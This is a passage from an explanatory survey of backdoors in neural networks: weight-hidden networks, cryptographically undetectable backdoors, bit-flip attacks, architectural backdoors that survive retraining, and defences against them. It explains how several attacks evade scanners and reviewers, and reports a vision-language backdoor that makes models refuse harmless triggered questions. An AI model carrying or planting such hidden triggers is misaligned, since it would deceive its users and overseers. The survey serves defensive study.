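The survey that introduced the poisoning/non-poisoning division also counts a very different design as a weights-oriented attack. TrojanNet, described in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020), hides a second network in the weights of the first. It is unrelated to the structural attack that Tang and colleagues also named TrojanNet. In one order, the weights form a network for a public task, such as recognising objects. A short secret key generates a permutation, or reordering, that turns the same weights into a network for a secret task, such as identifying people.

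The two networks learn together. At each step, the training program computes the public network's error, rearranges the weights, computes the secret network's error and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two errors. A large network has enough capacity to learn both tasks. A ResNet-50 that learned both CIFAR-10 and a second task, the 100-class CIFAR-100, scored 94.33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.45% when it learned CIFAR-10 alone.

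Guo and colleagues envisioned industrial espionage in which an employee publishes a harmless model and an accomplice uses the key to extract a stolen model from it. An attacker who wants to use the design as a backdoor also needs software on the victim's machine that rearranges the weights when the trigger appears.

Guo and colleagues proved that a certain detection problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any permutation of a given network's weights brings its error on a given labelled data set for the secret task below a given threshold. This doesn't show that detection is almost impossible, as the survey concluded, because NP-completeness implies only that no efficient method solves every instance, unless P equals NP. Many instances may still be easy. For example, programs routinely solve large practical cases of Boolean satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete.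 One of Guo and colleagues' proofs uses a linear model whose weights are all 1 or −1, with artificial data that encode a logic puzzle. The proof shows that some such cases are hard, but not whether trained image classifiers are among them.

Their own experiment suggests the search can be easy in practice. They took a clean network that had learned only CIFAR-100, trained a separate network on CIFAR-10, and used a standard matching algorithm to reorder the first network's weights so they resembled the second's. The reordered network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. A network with a CIFAR-10 model deliberately hidden in it scored 92.84% in a comparable test.

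But if clean networks also contain good permutations, finding one is weak evidence of tampering. The detection threshold would have to fall in the roughly two-point gap between 90.6% and 92.84%, and the inspector would have to know or guess the secret task. So detection may well be difficult, but mainly because of false alarms, which the NP-completeness proof does not address.

An inspector can also look for a second set of stored averages. Many image networks store averages of their internal signals, and a hidden network needs its own set. Guo and colleagues avoid leaving this trace by using a different kind of normalisation that stores no averages. The backdoor still depends on the software that rearranges the weights, and a defender can look for that software without solving the permutation problem.

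### Backdoors with a cryptographic guarantee

Cryptographers generate keys at random, so they need problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of hardness to backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their first construction can be added to any classifier and checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest supplier of a loan classifier could tell a customer how to slightly change the numbers in an application so that the bank's model approves it. Someone without the key who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover someone who can read the model's weights.

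The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the finished model and the training data, but only for certain simple learning methods, such as random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen functions before fitting a classifier. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one, provided that certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Kaneko's proof that a defender can recover a trigger rule learned from poisoned labels doesn't apply, because this attack doesn't change the labels.

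This rules out a scanner that works for every kind of model, though backdoors in ordinary deep networks may still be detectable, since the second construction doesn't extend to them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest defences that don't rely on detection. The client could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that it ran correctly, or add random noise to each input. The noise disrupts the backdoor if the client knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input and the attacker has not planned for the noise.

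### What each defence can see

Whether a defence works against a weight edit depends largely on when the edit happens.

| Defence | Weights altered before the publisher signs the file | File altered after signing | Memory altered while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or checksum on the file | No protection | Detects it | No protection |
| Backdoor scan before deployment | May detect it | May detect it | No protection |
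| Fine-tuning before deployment | May remove it | May remove it | Makes the attack harder to plan |
| Error-correcting memory | No protection | No protection | Corrects some flips |
| Repeated checks of the running weights | No protection | Detects it if the reference is genuine | Detects it at the next check |

A cryptographic checksum is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different result. If a publisher signs the checksum, users can confirm that they have the file the publisher released and that nobody edited the weights on a download server. This check takes little compute, but it doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or signed a file that already contained the backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that bit flips in the last stage of training end up in the saved model, so the publisher would then sign the altered weights.

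A scan such as Neural Cleanse examines the weights as they are when it runs, so it can't detect a bit that an intruder flips afterward in the running model. Scanning the file again won't help, because Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory. Roy and colleagues note that an auditor who reloads the model from disk gets a clean copy and finds nothing. Reloading also removes the backdoor, so regular restarts from a verified file at least force the attacker to start over.

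Rakin and colleagues and Li, Meng and colleagues both describe their attacks as practically immune to backdoor detectors for this reason. That immunity comes from timing, so a scan of the altered weights might still find the backdoor. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes attacks on the last layer as easier to detect and remove than others, because a defender can concentrate on that layer. An attacker can also prepare a model for a later flip. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes a released model that behaves normally and passes detection, but turns malicious after one more bit flip on average. According to Li, Meng and colleagues, that flip affects only one chosen input, so it is not a full backdoor.

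Fine-tuning before deployment changes the weights that an attacker has studied. Li, Meng and colleagues trained their networks for five more rounds and then tried ONEFLIP again, also flipping neighbouring bits of the chosen weight. Average success on CIFAR-10 dropped to 13%, but the best combination of weight and trigger still reached over 99%. An attacker who doesn't have the new weights would have to find that combination by trial and error on the victim's machine. Fine-tuning therefore offers protection as long as the owner keeps the new weights private. It is less dependable against an edit already in the file, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

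Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the computer repair isolated errors. This makes Rowhammer harder, but researchers have flipped bits in such memory too, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), and most consumer machines don't have it. Roy and colleagues propose keeping model weights off memory pages with bits known to flip. On one chip, this cut ROBBIN's success rate from 95% to 62% on one version of a network and from 90% to 49% on another. The trigger achieves those lower rates by itself. But the computer can't use the excluded pages for weights, and they made up between 7% and 61% of the memory on the three chips.

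The most direct defence against later bit flips is to check the running weights repeatedly against a trusted checksum. Li, Meng and colleagues object that an attacker can strike between checks and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. They are right, but a flipped bit stays flipped, so the next full check will find it unless the attacker restores it first. With a check every ten minutes, a backdoor would normally work undetected for at most ten minutes rather than months, though that may be long enough to get one stop sign misread.

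Some schemes reduce overhead by checking only the weights or bits that known attacks tend to target. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes an attack that evades several of these schemes by changing other numbers that the software loads into memory alongside the weights. Checks should therefore cover all the data the model uses.

Two designs from late 2026 move the checking into hardware. *SANAI* (2026) stores check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, where they barely affect the network, and scrambles them with a secret key. In a test on a small image classifier, its circuit detected every single-bit flip and added about half a percent to the chip's area. It raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. *BARE-AI* (2026) monitors inference for unusual behaviour, and its detection accuracy was at least 93.8% against attacks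 designed to evade it. Its monitor sits in a type of on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. A software check needs similar protection, because an attacker who can alter both the weights and the reference checksum can make them match.

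## How is a backdoor built into a network's structure, and what stops it?

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes attaching a very small network, called TrojanNet, to a finished classifier. Guo and colleagues' unrelated design has the same name.

### A small module beside the host

TrojanNet's module reads a 4-by-4-pixel square at a fixed place in the image. Sixteen pixels, each black or white, can form 65,536 patterns. Tang and colleagues used the 4,368 patterns with exactly five black pixels, which look like scraps of a QR code and rarely occur in photographs. The module has four layers of eight neurons, plus an output layer with one neuron per pattern. The attacker assigns a pattern to each label they want to control and deletes the unused output neurons.

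A final layer merges the module's output with that of the host, the original classifier. For each label,

merged score = α · (module's score) + (1 − α) · (host's score),

with α = 0.7. Suppose someone sticks the pattern for "speed limit" on a stop sign. The host is 98% sure that it sees a stop sign, which adds 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 to "stop". The module recognises its pattern with full confidence and adds 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to "speed limit", which wins. The host can never add more than 0.3 to any label, so the module is certain to win once its own confidence passes 3/7, or about 43%. On ordinary images the module outputs zero for every label. The host's scores all shrink to 30% of their size, but their order stays the same, and so does the answer.

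Tang and colleagues divide the shrunken scores by 0.1 and then apply softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. As written, their formula doesn't restore the host's original confidence. If the host gave its answer 100% confidence, that falls to about 32% with 43 labels and about 2% with 1,000. An owner who knew the original confidence scores could notice the drop. Tang and colleagues measured only accuracy, which hardly changes.

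They call the attack "training-free", but only the host classifier needs no training. They trained the module for 1,000 passes, first on the trigger patterns and then on a growing share of other patterns and random patches of photographs, for which it had to output zeros. An attacker needs to train the module only once, and attaching it to a classifier takes seconds.

Tang and colleagues used TrojanNet to give every label its own trigger on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points from 93.7%. BadNets does not scale like this, because the network has to learn each trigger from poisoned images. When Tang and colleagues raised the number of target labels from one to eight on a traffic-sign classifier, the attack success rate of BadNets fell from 97.4% to 52.3%. The basic TrojanNet trigger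 works only near its preset position, so shifting or cropping the image should disrupt it. Tang and colleagues addressed this with a larger add-on that first searches the image for the trigger.

They also ran two detectors on the traffic-sign classifier. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger, and NeuronInspect looks for odd patterns in the pixels that influence each label. Both gave BadNets a score above the alarm threshold and TrojanNet a score close to that of a clean model. The detectors rely on gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would alter the output. Since TrojanNet's module has learned to output zero for everything except its exact trigger patterns, slight changes to an ordinary image barely affect the module's output, and the gradients don't show where the trigger is.

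The set-up also favoured the attack because all 43 labels had a trigger, so no single label could stand out in Neural Cleanse's results. However, Tang and colleagues report that the reconstructed patches were as large as those for clean labels, which supports the gradient explanation.

They did not test whether a defender could find the module in the network graph, the map of the model's operations and connections. It should be easy to see there. The graph has a second path from the image to the output and a merge layer after what should be the last layer, and a standard classifier has neither.

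### Models inside apps, and replaced subnets

In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) attacked models already compiled into phone apps. The attacker unpacks the model, adds a trigger detector and a switch that chooses between the normal answer and the attacker's, and repacks it. The detector is a small network trained separately to recognise a physical object anywhere in the camera's view. In tests with images from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The added parts slowed the model by less than two milliseconds per image and reduced its accuracy by at most 1.4%. Li, Hua and colleagues also examined 116 Android apps and found that 54 had a model an attacker could easily replace.

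The survey that divides backdoors into poisoning-based and non-poisoning-based also lists subnet replacement as a structural attack. Yet Qi, Zhu and Xie (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, describe it as "directly modifying a limited number of model parameters". The attacker, who knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights, overwrites a narrow chain of neurons with a small network that responds to the trigger. Childress and colleagues cite a success rate above 99% on ImageNet, with accuracy down by less than 2%. A follow-up, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), extended the attack to physical triggers.

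Subnet replacement is better classed as a weights-oriented attack. Setting a weight to zero cuts a connection as effectively as deleting it, so an attacker can isolate a chain of neurons without changing the architecture. Comparing the network's graph before and after the attack therefore reveals nothing, but comparing its weights with a clean copy immediately reveals the change, and retraining from scratch erases it. The attack resembles TrojanNet only in its result, a separate trigger detector inside a working model.

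### Backdoors that survive retraining

TrojanNet's module stores what it has learned in weights, so an owner can destroy it by resetting every weight in the model, including the module's. An architectural backdoor detects its trigger with fixed arithmetic, which has no weights to reset. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea by adding a path from the raw image to a late layer of an ordinary classifier.

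With the settings given for the first version, the path computes (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ for each pixel, where x runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. A white pixel gives about 224, while a black pixel or one with x = 0.5 gives about 0.01. The final version applies the same kind of formula to the image and to its negative, averages each result over small regions, and multiplies the two. The product is large only where black and white pixels lie close together, as they do in the trigger, a small checkerboard. The network adds this product to its internal signals, and a large product overwhelms them.

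The detector has to read the raw image, because retraining changes what the network's internal signals mean in ways the attacker can't predict. It also has to activate rarely on ordinary images, because the network learns to compensate if the detector activates often during training. The first version responded to any small white patch, which many ordinary images contain.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive retraining. They put three kinds into classifiers trained on CIFAR-10: BadNets, a manual edit of the weights, and the architectural backdoor. Then, as a defender might, they kept each architecture but reset all the weights and trained on IMDB-WIKI photographs of 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times for each attack. Afterwards, the trigger affected the BadNets and hand-edited networks no more than networks that had never been attacked. It cut the accuracy of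 the architectural networks about eightfold, to the level of guessing. These networks were also somewhat less accurate on photographs without the trigger.

This result measures accuracy rather than attack success rate, because the attacker had no target label. Accuracy collapsed because the network gave the same answer to every triggered image, in one example the actor Will Smith. A constant answer is right for about one photograph in 12. Which answer the network gives depends on the weights the defender happens to train, so the attacker can make a face recogniser fail on triggered images but can't choose whom it names.

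In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a variant that feeds the signal to a single output neuron. After retraining on CIFAR-10, this variant produced the chosen label every time. They preferred the untargeted design because an unusual output layer is much easier to notice.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of the remaining limits. They built logic gates from common operations that have no weights, and used the gates to detect any pattern they chose. All twelve of their designs had a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and left benign accuracy unchanged. The median design took nine extra lines of code. Because an exact detector never fires on clean training data, networks trained with and without it had bit-for-bit identical weights, so a scanner that reads only weights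 cannot detect the backdoor.

### New targets in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks aim to do more than make a model output a wrong label. A server often processes several users' requests in one batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that let one user read or alter what the model returns to another user in the same batch. According to Childress and colleagues, the same research found 269 real models that leaked data between requests by accident, because their designers had misused one operation. A suspicious structure therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. *ShadowLogic* (2025) places hidden logic in the exported graph file of a language model.

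*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that handle both pictures and text. When a trigger word appears in the prompt, the altered model adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal signals at one layer, which pushes it towards a behaviour the attacker chose. One version of the attack made Qwen3-VL refuse every harmless question that contained the trigger, and made another model refuse at least 98.7% of them. Neither model lost accuracy on questions without the trigger.

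Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't affect the trigger detector, which has no trainable weights. But retraining from scratch would probably defeat the attack, because the list of numbers was computed for the original weights and would be of little use with new ones.

The attack reaches its victims through the code included with many public models, which the loading program runs if the user permits it. Briglia and colleagues point out that this request for permission is a poor warning sign, because legitimate models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require permission.

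### Comparing graphs and replacing code

The table compares the defences against three of these attacks. Entries with "should" are inferences from how the attack works, and the papers that introduced the attacks did not test them.

| Defence | TrojanNet | Architectural backdoor | Subnet replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the graph with a trusted reference | Should find it | Should find it | Finds nothing |
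| Loading the weights into trusted code | Should remove it | Should remove it | No effect |
| Resetting and retraining all weights | Should remove it | Failed in tests | Should remove it |
| Human review of the model code | Should find it if the reviewer knows the standard design | Unreliable in small studies | Finds nothing |
| Automated graph analysis | Should find it | May find simple designs | Finds nothing |

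Harmless differences between graphs make it harder to find a backdoor by comparing them. Langford and colleagues note, for example, that the ResNet-18 in one widely used library differs from both the original publication and a popular community version. A new design has no outside reference to compare against. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a malicious compiler inserts the backdoor. Comparing the compiled model guards against such attacks, but ordinary compilers also rearrange the graph for speed, which makes harmless differences harder to tell from malicious ones.

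A defender can remove a structural backdoor without recognising it by loading only the supplier's weights into independently written model code from a trusted source. That code doesn't include TrojanNet's module and merge layer, and the host model works as before because its weights never changed. The method should also work on architectural backdoors with exact detectors, because Langford and colleagues found the same weights with and without the backdoor. A less exact detector may have influenced training, so the defender needs to check the cleaned model's accuracy. The defence fails if the trusted code is compromised, if no independent version exists, or if the backdoor is in the weights.

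### Can reviewers or programs spot the extra parts?

The figure of 37% for human reviewers comes from a small study. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, and gave them two minutes per model. The reviewers were told that a backdoor might be present, and they found it in 11 of 30 reviews of infected models. They also flagged something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. They found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of two designs, but in only 3 of 19 reviews of the other four. Langford and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

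Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners, mostly doctoral students, more time and only the relevant files. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, before they were warned. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. Both studies are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and neither tested professional auditors working for days with a reference to compare against. They do show that a quick read of the code is not a safe way to check for backdoors.

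A program can narrow the search for a backdoor by tracing signals whose meaning is fixed in advance, such as the raw input, the final output or the output of frozen layers. An attacker who doesn't know the final weights can only build a detector on these signals, so a defender can ask why any of them bypass the trainable layers. This would expose both TrojanNet and the original checkerboard design. But some legitimate networks also have unusual paths, and Langford and colleagues show a harmless object detector whose graph looks much like a backdoor. Banning specific components wouldn't work well either, because they found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate from four operations. Torchviz, a common tool for drawing networks, shows only the parts that have weights, so it omits most architectural backdoors.

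Langford and colleagues also asked two chatbots to review the six infected models in January 2024. GPT-3.5 found no backdoors, while Google's Bard did better than the human reviewers but often flagged harmless parts. Both systems are long out of date, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could find.

Other defences act on the signals and leave the graph as it is. Langford and colleagues put small trainable layers before the input and after the output, which distorted the trigger before it reached the backdoor's detector and slightly reduced accuracy. Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that measures how much the internal signals change from one layer to the next. It caught all 500 triggered prompts on Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. On an image-search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on 9.93% of clean ones. These rates may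 not hold for other structural backdoors, because they designed the monitor around their own attack, which adds a sudden jump at one layer.

There is little evidence about architectural backdoors outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a commercial scanner, raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Those warnings cover every kind of unsafe or suspicious file, and only some concern architectural backdoors. As of 2025, when they wrote, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden branches in those files.
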